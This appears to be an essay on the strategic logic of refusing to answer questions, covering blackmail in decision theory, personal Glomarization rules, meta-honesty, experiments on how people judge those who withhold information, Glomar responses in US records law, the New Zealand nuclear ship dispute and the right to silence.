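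Soto agreed, but replied that an updateless agent must still decide in advance which information will affect its actions, and that it may decide badly. The target in the example can learn everything about the threatener without breaking her policy. She still loses 10, because she chose the policy on the mistaken assumption that he would probably back down. Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge that updateless agents must stay ignorant, but it doesn't address Soto's main worry, that agents with different priors can adopt policies that clash.

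### Milder commitments and programs that read each other

The target can reduce the damage by committing to refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable, rather than every time. If she pays with a probability of 24 per cent and the threatener knows this, threatening her is worth 4 × 0.24 − 1 = −0.04 to him, so he leaves her alone if he responds to her policy at all. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 8.32 on average instead of 10. She loses no deterrence, provided that he can estimate the probability accurately enough to know that it is below 25 per cent.

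A commenter on Soto's post suggested a similar approach for Chicken, in which two programs can read each other before they act. Each program looks for a plan that both would carry out, such as a shared coin toss to decide who yields, and does its part if it is confident that the other will too. If they can't agree, it chooses a response that leaves the other slightly worse off on average than the agreement would have. The other programmer then does best by writing a program that agrees. Going straight to make a cautious opponent swerve becomes unprofitable, because the opponent also goes straight often enough to offset the gain.

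This would also solve the problem of recognition, since a threatener who can read the target's program doesn't have to guess her policy from her motive. But the two programs must use compatible standards for a fair agreement, or each may punish the other for not accepting its terms. If each tries to predict the other by running it, both may run forever. And a programmer who expects to gain by committing early may write a program that never reads the other. Soto considers such agreements one of the more hopeful possibilities, but only where both sides initially think it safe to learn about each other.

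Another proposal is a mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others decide. In the example, the threatener would have time to discover that the target will refuse, and could withdraw his threat before it harmed either of them. The target would also have time to discover his policy, so each might still hold out in the hope that the other would withdraw first.

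### Refusing once the threat is live

If deterrence fails, the target must refuse a threat that has already been made, and several philosophers think this is plainly irrational. Schwarz imagines someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, but he isn't infallible. His target is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so her refusal can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He argues that although people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed, this is irrelevant to her now because she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

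He doesn't claim that this refutes functional decision theory, since its defenders find paying as irrational as he finds refusing, and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also accepts that agents known to follow the theory would face blackmail less often. But he complains that the theory's defenders evaluate refusal by situations in which no blackmailer has made a demand, so there is nothing to refuse.

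Refusal is hard to justify at Schwarz's stakes, even by the policy calculation. If ruin would cost the agent $1 million and the blackmailer always threatens payers, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million times. If the blackmailer is less accurate than that, an updateless agent would pay the dollar too. The two sides therefore disagree only when a blackmailer accurate enough to make refusal the better policy has threatened a refuser by mistake.

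MacAskill presents a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who simulated the agent and is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. If the predictor had expected the agent to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She left a note explaining this. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody can learn from her example.

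Under functional decision theory, she takes the left box. In advance, this policy carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death and otherwise saves her $100. But once the bomb is in front of her, following it means burning to death to save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If an agent is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking the left box violates this principle, and so does refusing to pay a blackmailer who is certain to carry out his threat.

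Defenders of the theory reply that Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle when he pays the driver after reaching town. Anyone who thinks he should pay must therefore reject the principle, though a consistent causal decision theorist will say that he should keep his money. Some defenders add that the agent facing the bomb can't be sure she is real, because the predictor's simulation of her might have seen the same bomb and note. But MacAskill can stipulate that she is certain she is real. This reply also gives a blackmail target no reason to refuse if the blackmailer judged her by her circumstances and never simulated her.

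Another reply treats the theory as an account of which commitments to have. MacAskill notes that one can evaluate dispositions, characters and rules as well as acts, and that the best disposition doesn't always lead to the best act. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear which they are evaluating. If they are evaluating commitments, a defender can admit that once a threat has been made, refusing is worse for the target than paying. She refuses because she made a commitment that was worth having, and keeping it means refusing even when that leaves her worse off. Much of the dispute is then about whether to call her refusal rational.

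On this interpretation, the theory gives her no reason to refuse if she first hears of it after receiving the blackmailer's letter, because she has no earlier commitment to keep. Even someone who made the commitment in time must be able to keep it. The threatener relies on Schwarz's argument for paying when he infers from her motive that she will give in. If that argument would convince her once she has been threatened, he is right about her.

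Schwarz suggests that people can also be made to refuse by changing what they want. Suppose the target would lose 10 if the blackmailer carried out his threat, but she is proud, and exposing him would give her satisfaction worth 8. She would then lose only 2 overall, so she prefers refusing to paying 3 and needs no special decision theory. A blackmailer who knows how proud she is can infer from her motives that she will refuse, and leaves her alone. But if he sees only that she has 10 to lose, he still threatens her, and she loses 2 instead of nothing.

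## A personal rule of neither confirming nor denying

A blackmailer usually knows his target's secret before he approaches her. Other people who might discover it start by asking her. If she is unwilling to lie to them, she can only refuse to answer, and then she has to decide which other questions to refuse.

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), a LessWrong post, proposes the rule that a person should refuse to answer any question with a possible answer she would want to conceal if it were true, whether or not it is true. *Glomarization* means replying that one can neither confirm nor deny something. The word comes from the name of a ship that the CIA wanted to keep secret.

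### Why refusing only when guilty fails

The FAQ describes someone whose only crime is to have urinated in public with a bag over her head. The police have a short list of suspects and ask her whether she did it. She doesn't want to lie or confess, so she refuses to answer. They then ask about murder, bank robbery and drug dealing, and each time she truthfully says no. The police now know that she is the culprit, because public urination is the only offence she won't discuss. In LessWrong's entry on Glomarization, a witness makes the same mistake when she refuses to say whether she slept with a man in New York or Chicago, but then denies having done so in Miami.

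If she refuses only when guilty, a single refusal proves her guilt. If she also refuses when innocent, the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was when Alice hid both high and low cards.

Taken literally, the rule would stop her from telling anyone what she did today, because one possible answer is that she stole the questioner's car. The FAQ therefore allows exceptions based on costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that the embarrassing answer is true, C what it would cost her to admit it, and B what she would gain by truthfully denying it, both compared with refusing. She should refuse if

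pC > (1 − p)B

When the police question her, C may be a jail sentence and B only a little goodwill, so she refuses. The FAQ contrasts this with a lottery that pays $1 million but excludes Canadians. A winner who would rather keep her address private should still give it. If she lives in Canada, she loses a little privacy, and if she lives elsewhere, she gets the million.

She must estimate p as if she didn't know whether she did it. If she used that knowledge, p would be 1 when she was guilty and 0 when she was innocent, so she would again refuse only when guilty. The LessWrong entry uses the point of view of the questioner, who doesn't know that she has never robbed a bank, even if she does. It recommends refusing when he would think it sufficiently likely that she might have been someone who didn't want to answer honestly.

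### Who would want such a rule?

The FAQ raises the obvious objection that anyone who adopts the rule must have committed a crime, because someone who never had could answer every question about crime honestly and lose nothing.

The FAQ replies that someone who has committed no crime might commit one later. If she said no for years and began refusing to answer the day after her first offence, the change would reveal the offence, so she has to refuse from the start. The imaginary questioner then asks whether she is planning a crime, and the FAQ answers that the rule is worth following even for a small chance of an offence decades from now.

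Whether she should adopt the rule depends on p, her chance of ever having an offence to hide, and on the FAQ's comparison of harms and benefits. Suppose that admitting an offence would leave her worse off by 1,000 and truthfully denying one would leave her better off by 5. She should then adopt the rule only if p is above about half a per cent. A woman who puts her chance at 5 per cent adopts it, and a woman who puts hers at 0.1 per cent answers the questions. If their estimates are at all accurate, the woman who refuses to answer is more likely to have something to hide. The reply therefore shows that an innocent person might adopt the rule, but it also gives the questioner a reason to suspect people who do.

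A commenter on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, another LessWrong post, says in passing that people who often do things they want to hide are more likely to use such a policy.

The FAQ also replies that the rule covers subjects besides crime. Someone who has committed a crime but never had sex must refuse questions about sex as well, or her refusals would point to the crime. Someone who has broken no law may refuse questions about crime to hide an affair or protect another person's privacy. Suppose everyone who adopts the rule has exactly one secret, which is equally likely to concern any of ten subjects. A detective who asks about one subject and is refused an answer can infer only a 10 per cent chance that the secret concerns it. But he can be certain that the person has a secret, and a prospective employer or husband may care more about that than about its subject.

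The FAQ mentions cooperation with counterfactual selves, the people she would have been if her life had gone differently, only briefly and treats it as unnecessary to the argument. Yet unlike the other reasons, it could keep a refusal from revealing motive or guilt. Alice hides a low card because she might have drawn a high one, and a woman with no secrets could likewise refuse because she might have had some. If everyone chose as if nobody yet knew how much she would have to hide, p would be the same for all of them, so either all of them would adopt the rule or none would. When people reason from their own future secrets, each uses her own p, and those with a higher p are more likely to adopt the rule.

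But a questioner has to go by how people actually choose. Many people with nothing to hide have never considered refusing to answer for the sake of someone they might have been, and some would reject the idea. The candid Alice could object that the person who would benefit has aims she doesn't share.

### From a refusal to guilt

Some invented figures show how much a questioner can learn. Suppose that 20 per cent of people have something to protect, and that 60 per cent of them adopt the rule, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. The questioner asks about one particular offence. Among people with something to protect, 30 per cent committed it. Among the rest 1 per cent did, and they don't mind who knows. Within each group, guilty and innocent people are equally likely to adopt the rule. Anyone who hasn't adopted it answers the question. In a population of 10,000, this gives:

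| | People | Refuse | Guilty | Guilty and refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to protect | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 360 |
| Nothing to protect | 8,000 | 400 | 80 | 4 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,600 | 680 | 364 |

A refusal should raise the questioner's estimate of the probability of guilt from 6.8 per cent, before he asks, to 364/1,600, or 22.75 per cent.

He gets there in two steps. Of the 1,600 people who refuse, 1,200 have something to protect, so the probability that she has such a motive rises from 20 to 75 per cent. He then asks what people with and without that motive have done:

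0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 1% = 22.75%

All 1,600 of these people would have refused whether they were guilty or innocent. As with the job applicants who valued their privacy, a refusal is evidence of guilt only through what it indicates about the person's motive.

The inference would be weaker if more people with nothing to protect adopted the rule. A third of them, instead of one in twenty, would have to adopt it to bring the probability of guilt after a refusal down to 10 per cent. But an innocent person who adopts the rule gives up the chance to clear herself with an honest denial, and this is the pressure that causes unraveling.

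Now suppose that the people who have something to protect but haven't adopted the rule refuse whenever they are guilty. This adds 240 guilty refusers and raises the probability of guilt after a refusal to about 33 per cent. If nobody followed the rule, a refusal from one of these 240 would prove her guilt. Her refusal doesn't prove it here because innocent people who follow the rule also refuse, but refusals like hers make those innocent people look guiltier.

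The FAQ's writer tries to avoid this confusion by posting the rule in public, so that anyone who later asks an awkward question can see that the rule came first. In the example, a dated post shows that its writer isn't one of the 240 who refuse only because they are guilty, which brings the probability back down from 33 to 22.75 per cent. The post can't lower it to 6.8 per cent, because people with something to protect are also more likely to write one.

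If the 240 lie instead, they do better than the people who follow the rule, because only about 3 per cent of those who deny the offence are then guilty. The FAQ rejects lying because its writer wants to be able to make promises that others believe, which someone who sometimes lies can't do. A questioner who knows this can trust what she does say, but he can also reason that if she were innocent and had no such rule, she would have said she was innocent.

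She also has to keep to the rule. In a 2024 addendum, the FAQ's writer admits to having sometimes told the truth in the heat of the moment, and concludes that following through matters more than planning replies to ever stranger questions. Lapses are harmful if they are more common when she is innocent. Suppose she has something to protect and there is a 30 per cent chance that she is guilty. If she always refuses when guilty but blurts out an honest denial half the time when innocent, a refusal raises the probability of her guilt to 46 per cent. The addendum suggests that after a lapse she should say she ought to have been refusing all along, and say nothing more. But if she remembers the rule only when the questions get close to something she wants to hide, that is also a clue.

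### Refusing at random

Someone who can't refuse to answer every time can refuse at random. The FAQ's example is a person who robs banks on 1 per cent of days. To hide this, she needs to refuse to discuss only 2 per cent of her days, or 10 per cent to be safer. These must include every day she robs a bank, with the rest picked at random from her innocent days.

If g is the share of guilty days and r is the share of days on which she refuses, then

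P(guilty | refusal) = g/r

If she refuses to answer on 2 per cent of days, half of her refusals fall on guilty days, and if she refuses on 10 per cent, one in ten do. The probability of guilt after a refusal stays at the original 1 per cent only if she refuses every day. Random refusal therefore hides less than a consistent rule, but it lets her talk freely on most days.

The FAQ concedes that the rate of refusals also reveals something. If someone refuses on 2 per cent of days, about seven a year, an observer who keeps count can infer that she had something to hide on at most seven days and nothing to hide on the other 358. He could infer neither if she always refused.

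She has to be careful when questions are connected. Suppose that the police think the same person committed two robberies on different days, and that they put the chance that she did both at 1 per cent. At the 10 per cent rate, she refuses on one innocent day in eleven. If the police ask about only one of the days, a refusal raises the probability of her guilt to 10 per cent. If they ask about both and she refuses both times, it rises to

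0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)²) = 55%

because an innocent person would rarely have picked both days by chance. She can avoid this by deciding at random once for the whole series of questions, then giving the same response to each of them.

Commenters on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* discuss using a hundred-sided die to decide when to conceal an answer. One objects that rolling the die looks suspicious. The answer is that the person using it must roll it every day, whether or not she has anything to hide, because rolling it for the first time when she needs an excuse does her no good. Another commenter thinks deniability is most of the value. Someone who asks such a question often suspects the answer already, so she only needs to leave him without usable proof. A modest rate of innocent refusals may be enough for that.

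### Too many selves to protect

In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky argues that no one can follow this rule with complete consistency. Suppose that last night he helped a marijuana seller hide from federal agents, and a friend casually asks what he was doing. If he refuses to say, he must also refuse on every ordinary evening, because on any evening he might have been hiding someone. But almost any question has some possible answer that he would want to hide, so he could answer almost nothing. The agents also know nothing of his habits and would not be impressed by a refusal.

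He thinks refusal does work for narrow subjects where listeners understand the reason for it. His examples are which submarines carry nuclear weapons and who wrote an anonymously published document.

*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* responds with a milder formula. Instead of refusing to answer, she says that she went to bed early or else she doesn't want to tell. If she adds the second clause to everything she says about her life, out loud or by prior agreement with her friends, she can share nearly all of it without ever saying anything false. If she instead said that she went to bed early or did something she doesn't want to talk about, a friend who learned that she had stayed up late would know she had done something dubious. He couldn't conclude this from the shorter formula.

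Her friends can't rely as much on what she says, since any particular statement may now be a cover. One commenter says he would value a friendship less with this convention attached. Another thinks people already have an unspoken version of it, and describes a wedding where a friend noticed that his wife wasn't having her usual drink and asked if she was pregnant. His wife, who was pregnant, smiled, said "yep" and took a sip of beer. The friend concluded that she probably wasn't, but didn't feel betrayed later, because she had understood from the joking tone not to put much weight on the answer.

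Yudkowsky's alternative is *meta-honesty*. A meta-honest person lies only where an unusually honest person would, and truthfully answers questions about the kinds of situation in which she would lie. Suppose she says that she stayed at home last night. A friend who knows her code can conclude that she wasn't at the cinema, because she would not lie about that. He can also rule out a secret date, because she would have refused to answer rather than lie about it. But he learns nothing about whether she was hiding a fugitive, because she would have said the same thing if she had been.

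The code lets a person conceal what she did by being open about what she would do, but this openness can reveal her motives. If she tells a federal agent that she would lie to protect a marijuana seller, he learns that she is the kind of person who might be hiding one. Yudkowsky therefore forbids using questions about the code to find out facts. Someone asked such a question should reply only in general terms, or say that it comes too close to the facts, whether or not she has anything to hide. In a dialogue he wrote to illustrate the code, a character declines to say which laws he thinks are unjust.

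Another of his dialogues shows that departing from the expected evasions can be a clue. A Gestapo officer who knows the code asks Yudkowsky whether he would lie about having Jews in his attic. Yudkowsky gives an evasive answer that a loyal Nazi could also have given, and the officer sends his men to search the attic. When Yudkowsky asks what would have happened if he had sworn that he would never lie about such a thing, the officer says he would have sent twice as many men and detained Yudkowsky, because an honest Nazi who understood the code would not have answered that way.

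The officer's reasoning works only if both men know the code. An officer who had never heard of it might take the evasive answer as a sign of guilt and the flat denial as a sign of innocence. The officer in the example already strongly suspected Yudkowsky, so even the right answer did not prevent a search. Yudkowsky thinks nobody is likely to face this situation, but he worries that meta-honesty is too subtle for most people to use, and that some would treat it as permission to lie.

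### What people think of someone who won't answer

A refusal gives a careful questioner some reason for suspicion. John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, studied how suspicious a refusal actually makes people. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Business School studies* (2015) described the work under its earlier title, "What Hiding Reveals".

The Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal than to hide* (2016) gives figures for several of the seven experiments. In the first, 126 people chose between two possible dates who had filled in a questionnaire, with questions such as whether they had ever failed to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. One had answered "frequently" and the other had ticked "Choose not to answer". Sixty-four per cent chose the one who admitted it. John found this so surprising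 that she repeated the experiment several times.

Her surprise was reasonable, because the silent candidate was at worst as bad as the one who confessed. Even a reader who assumed the worst, as he should under the theory of unraveling, would have no reason to prefer the confessor on the facts alone.

In two further experiments, participants rated a candidate who had answered every question, one who had declined to answer two, and one whose answers were partly missing because of a supposed computer glitch. They were most interested in the first and least interested in the one who had declined. Since the glitch also left gaps, the lower interest in the candidate who declined must come from the choice to withhold. The abstract of *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* attributes the harsh judgements to a loss of trust. Another two experiments examined this explanation.

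In an experiment about hiring, participants read how two applicants answered a question about the lowest grade they had ever received on a final exam at school. One admitted to an F and the other declined to answer. Eighty-nine per cent of participants chose the applicant with the F, even though participants guessed that the silent applicant's grade was higher.

John and colleagues also asked whether people foresee this reaction. They told some participants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana and were answering an employer's question about drugs. About 70 per cent of these participants declined to answer. Participants in the role of employer were more interested in hiring people who admitted to drug use than people who declined to answer.

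According to the Harvard Gazette (2016), participants still preferred the person who confessed even after learning that the fact the other person had withheld was less unpleasant. John and colleagues found that participants were just as harsh towards people who withheld something flattering, such as having given blood. Participants seem to have judged people for hiding the fact, since learning it should have corrected any wrong guess about what it was.

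Hersch and Shinall, in *Something to Talk About*, found a similar preference for openness in a study of more than 3,000 people. Employers often avoid asking about an applicant's family for fear of being accused of sex discrimination, but Hersch and Shinall found that withholding this information lowered women's chances of being hired. The study doesn't directly repeat the one by John and colleagues, because explaining family circumstances is not confessing to wrongdoing, but its much larger sample makes the general finding more credible.

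*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* reports a different result. Participants decided whether to trust a partner with money, sometimes after learning how generous the partner had been in an earlier game. They trusted partners who had kept quiet about their past behaviour about as much as partners who admitted to having been mean. They therefore treated silence as a confession, but gave no extra credit for confessing. Confession may count for less when what people confess is itself a reason to distrust them.

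People may also underestimate how much others dislike silence because they themselves see it as the more honest choice. Yudkowsky quotes the summary of seven experiments with 3,883 participants, which compared lying with leaving something out when either would benefit the listener. Speakers often thought leaving it out was more ethical, while listeners often thought lying was.

### Trusting a gap but not a refusal

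Other experiments have found that people trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 subjects play a game over 45 rounds. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver earned more for an accurate one. In theory, unraveling should lead senders to show everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see no number.

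Senders showed about 95 per cent of the 4s and 5s but withheld most of the 2s. This helped them, because receivers tended to guess too high. Receivers knew that hardly anyone shows a 1, but they underestimated how often senders show a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3. Many subjects who withheld numbers shrewdly as senders were naive as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it involves reasoning about what the sender would have done with other numbers.

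Receivers learned to be more sceptical when they found out the true number after every round, and behaviour eventually reached the outcome that theory predicts. Information about how often senders disclosed each number was not enough. Outside the laboratory, a person who accepts a refusal may never find out the true answer, so he has little chance to learn.

In *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read offer a way to reconcile these results with those of John and colleagues. In six experiments on consumers, they found that people often fail to distinguish information a seller has deliberately withheld from information missing for other reasons. Even people who notice that an omission is deliberate tend to guess generously about what was withheld. Participants assumed the worst only when the omission was very conspicuous and they could see several profiles side by side. Both conditions are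 met when a ticked box reading "Choose not to answer" appears beside another candidate's frank reply, but not when a salad dressing's label leaves out the fat content. Sah and Read cite a field study in which fat content appeared on the labels of only about 20 per cent of high-fat dressings, compared with nearly all low-fat ones.

Conspicuousness doesn't explain everything. Sah and Read say that participants in John and colleagues' study assumed the worst about people who declined to answer. But in the Los Angeles Times' account of the hiring experiment, participants thought the silent applicant had done better than an F and still turned the applicant down.

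The two bodies of research measured different things. Jin and colleagues' receivers had to estimate a hidden fact. They knew the sender's motive was to earn more money and had no reason to care about the sender's character. John and colleagues' participants were choosing someone to date or employ, so that person's trustworthiness mattered to them. People can therefore be too lenient when estimating a hidden fact and still think less of the person for hiding it.

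An employer who prefers the applicant with the F isn't necessarily making a mistake. Someone who is frank about a bad grade may also be honest at work, and the employer may care more about honesty than about the grade. This defence is weaker for the dating experiment, because the frank candidate had confessed to repeatedly deceiving partners about a disease.

In these experiments, the people who declined to answer ticked a box beside particular questions, and participants had no evidence that those people would have ticked it regardless of the truth. Someone with a rule might do better by explaining it beforehand. But the experiment with the computer glitch suggests that people object to the decision to withhold, and someone with such a rule has also made that decision, just earlier.

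If so, she should count this dislike as a reason against refusing. The dislike may also change who refuses. Ackfeld and Güth (2023) point out in *Personal information disclosure under competition for benefits* that when others disclose, people who value privacy more than otherwise similar peers may feel pressed to disclose as well. In the example of 10,000 people, 400 with nothing to protect followed the rule. If the pressure left only 80 of them still following it, the probability of guilt after a refusal would rise from 22.75 to about 28 per cent, and those who still refused would face more suspicion.

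The FAQ suggests that a questioner who really wants an answer should change the incentives. In its example, an employee won't discuss politics with her boss because she fears he would fire her for disagreeing with him. He could show her that he has worked happily with people whose politics he hated. If she believed him, she would no longer have that reason to refuse, and he could learn her opinions without guessing them from her silence.

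## Refusal as a rule for everyone: government secrecy and the right to silence

A questioner can ask why a woman chose a personal rule of refusing to answer, but this question doesn't arise if someone else imposed the rule on everybody. Suppose a law required all 10,000 people in the earlier example to refuse questions about the offence. A refusal would then leave the probability of guilt at 6.8 per cent instead of raising it to 22.75 per cent.

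Few real rules are this strict. Government secrecy rules usually let officials decide which questions to refuse, and the right to silence lets each suspect decide whether to answer. In both cases somebody still makes a choice, and an observer can ask why.

### The ship and the answer

In 1974 the CIA tried to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific using a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer. As a cover story, the billionaire Howard Hughes claimed he was mining the sea floor. Newspapers exposed the operation early in 1975, and then reported that the CIA had tried to keep them from publishing. Harriet Ann Phillippi, a journalist, requested the CIA's records of these attempts under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires US federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies.

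According to *Secrecy Creep* (Koningisor, 2021), the CIA might have tipped off the Soviets if it had cited a particular exemption, and it would have been lying if it had said that it had no records. So it replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the government's involvement. Lawyers now call this kind of reply a *Glomar response*.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit compared Phillippi to someone asking for a document that says either "Yes, we have records" or "No". She accepted that national security might sometimes justify withholding even that, but argued that the CIA should have to defend its refusal in public. A lower court had ruled against her after reading two secret affidavits. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision. It required the CIA to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as it could, and to let Phillippi challenge the explanation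 before any judge turned to secret evidence. Phillippi won that appeal, although the judges left open whether the CIA could still justify its answer. Some later accounts, including Unredacted (2012), wrongly report that the court upheld the CIA's position.

The CIA did not keep to the answer for long. The Carter administration abandoned it in May 1977 and acknowledged the CIA's role, according to vLex's *Phillippi v. CIA*, which gives a later ruling in the case. But the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981) reports a ruling that the CIA could still refuse to give Phillippi documents about its efforts to suppress the story.

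The CIA's refusal revealed little about its motive, since everyone expects an intelligence agency to want secrecy. But *‘Neither Confirm Nor Deny’* (2016), Oxford Pro Bono Publico's comparison of several countries' practices, points out that an agency has to refuse as consistently as a person with a rule of her own. In 1975 the CIA had no history of such answers that anyone could use to judge whether it would have said the same about a ship it had nothing to do with.

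### What an agency must show today

An agency that gives a Glomar response must show that merely saying whether the records exist would cause a harm covered by one of the exemptions. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates disputes over records requests, gives the example of a request for the police file on a person not publicly known to have been under investigation. Admitting that the file exists would damage that person's reputation even if the agency released none of it. In national security cases, courts give the agency's explanation substantial weight and accept it if it is logical or plausible.

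The agency doesn't have to look for the records first, as confirmed by an appeals court ruling summarised in *Court opinion issued June 9, 2023* (Mulvey, 2023). An official who hasn't searched is a little like Alice if she leaves her card face down, because the official's answer can't depend on what a search would have found. But other people in the agency may know what its files contain, and the official must still decide whether the request is the kind that calls for a refusal.

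An agency can make that decision less revealing by announcing it in advance, as the *Glomarization FAQ* did. According to OGIS, the CIA lists on its website ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records, including its covert relationships and its budget.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *We FOIA’d every federal agency for their ‘Glomar’ responses* gives the first systematic figures on how often agencies refuse in this way. Nearly 300 agencies and parts of agencies reported a total of more than 5,000 Glomar responses for the fiscal years 2017 to 2021, or about 1,000 a year. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued more than 2,700 of these. Other agencies mostly cited privacy and law enforcement, not national security. The true total is higher, since the FBI declined to provide data and the CIA had not supplied any.

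Only about a third of the agencies that replied had used the response. The NSA issued over 400 such refusals every year, so one from it is weak evidence that a particular request concerned something real. A refusal from an agency that normally answers may be stronger evidence, depending on how it treats similar requests when it has no records.

The Pennsylvania State Police have removed this source of evidence almost completely. Koningisor asked them for records about their own use of Glomar responses, and they answered that they could neither confirm nor deny having any covert investigative material of that kind. She found that they put this sentence in every reply to a public records request. Since they include it regardless of the request or what their files contain, it is no evidence about either.

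Koningisor objects to such practices because they let police departments hide things the public ought to know about, such as new surveillance equipment. Oxford Pro Bono Publico also describes a drawback of applying the rule consistently. American agencies have refused to deny activities so implausible that a denial would have done no harm, and such overuse makes people less willing to trust the government when it has a good reason for secrecy. New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service admits to refusing more often than it would like, because it fears that people could coordinate their requests and work out its secrets from the pattern of replies.

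### When officials have already talked

An agency that always gives the same answer controls only what people can learn from that answer. In January 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill particular people. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, because either answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them.

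The appeals court rejected this refusal in its 2013 opinion in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (FindLaw). President Obama had publicly discussed drone strikes against al-Qaeda. His adviser John Brennan had said in a speech that the government used its full range of intelligence capabilities to decide whether to carry out a strike. As CIA director, Leon Panetta had told an audience that the strikes in Pakistan were very precise and caused little collateral damage.

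None of them had said that the CIA had documents on drone strikes, but the judges inferred that it did. They thought that an agency responsible for gathering intelligence on national security must be interested in the strikes, and that its director could hardly have vouched for their precision without seeing any documents. They declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

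The judges inferred what was in the CIA's files from the agency's purpose and from what its director knew. They didn't need to infer anything from the refusal itself, so the CIA would have gained nothing by refusing more consistently. It lost only the right to conceal whether it had records, and could still argue for withholding their contents.

The Department of Justice's *Glomar*, a digest of rulings, describes a similar case from 2011. Government lawyers had questioned a man in open court about his work as an informant for the Drug Enforcement Administration. The court held that the agency could no longer refuse to confirm that he was an informant.

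Statements by people outside the agency do not have this effect. James Connell asked for records of the CIA's "operational control" over prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, a phrase he had found in a Senate committee's report. According to the Department of Justice's *Connell v. CIA* (2024), the appeals court held that the phrase was not an official acknowledgement because it came from Congress and not from the CIA or someone authorised to speak for it, even though the CIA had commented on the report and helped declassify it. In his petition to the Supreme Court, in the ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), Connell asks whether judges may instead weigh any relevant evidence that the records exist, as the federal appeals court in New York allows.

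Members of the public can believe the Senate committee, but the judges in Connell's case had to decide whether an official answer could still do harm. It might do so even if most people had already guessed the truth, because a foreign government can ignore a rumour more easily than an admission. A Glomar response can therefore remain lawful even when it no longer hides much from people who read the news.

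### A port that wants an assurance

The US Navy has a long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular ship carries nuclear weapons. The policy covers ships with and without nuclear weapons, and no captain can opt out. A foreign government therefore can't infer from the Navy's refusal to answer whether a visiting ship carries them. An enemy who can't tell which ships carry nuclear weapons has to be wary of all of them. The foreign government can see that this is why the Navy has the policy, but the motive is the same for every ship.

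In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government, led by David Lange, that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The United States then asked to send the USS Buchanan, a destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons but quite possibly had none on board. The United States would not say whether it did, and early in 1985 New Zealand turned the ship away. New Zealand was willing to accept a type of frigate that couldn't carry nuclear weapons, but the United States declined to send one. In 1986 the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty.

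New Zealand could refuse the Buchanan without concluding that it was armed, because it wanted an assurance that the ship was unarmed and the Navy's policy ruled out giving one for any ship. Suppose that 10 of every 100 ships that might visit are armed, and that a port admits only ships it knows to be unarmed. If the Navy answered truthfully, 90 could enter. Its silence perfectly hides which ships are armed, but it also keeps out all 100, so the Navy loses those 90 visits.

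The offer to accept a frigate would have let the United States visit without saying anything about nuclear weapons. But if it had answered every port's objection by sending a ship that couldn't carry them, its choice of ship would have amounted to an assurance that none were aboard. Unraveling could then have begun, with other countries asking for the same treatment and perhaps becoming more suspicious of any ship able to carry such weapons.

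New Zealand later found a way to admit ships without an American statement. Instead of responding to the American policy of not saying whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, it judged for itself whether the ship did. Under a law passed in 1987, the prime minister may admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, and can rely on other evidence to decide. That judgment became easier after the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the early 1990s. An American destroyer visited in 2016, and the Navy didn't have to give up its policy.

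### How a right to silence could help the innocent

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal suspects a right to silence. Suspects didn't write this rule, and innocent and guilty suspects have the same right, so nobody can infer anything about a suspect from her having it. But she must decide whether to use it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that innocent people are eager to explain themselves and that the right therefore helps only the guilty.

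In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) accept that innocent suspects rarely stay silent, but argue that the innocent benefit when guilty suspects do. A guilty suspect who invents a story doesn't know what evidence the police have. If the police can disprove the story, her lie becomes further evidence against her. Silence is safer as long as jurors aren't allowed to hold it against her. If guilty suspects choose silence, the suspects who tell a story are more often innocent, and jurors have more reason to believe them.

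If 50 innocent and 50 guilty suspects all deny the crime, half of the denials are true. If 30 of the guilty stay silent instead, 50 of the remaining 70 denials are true, or about 71 per cent. The innocent become more credible without changing what they say, because fewer guilty suspects make the same denial.

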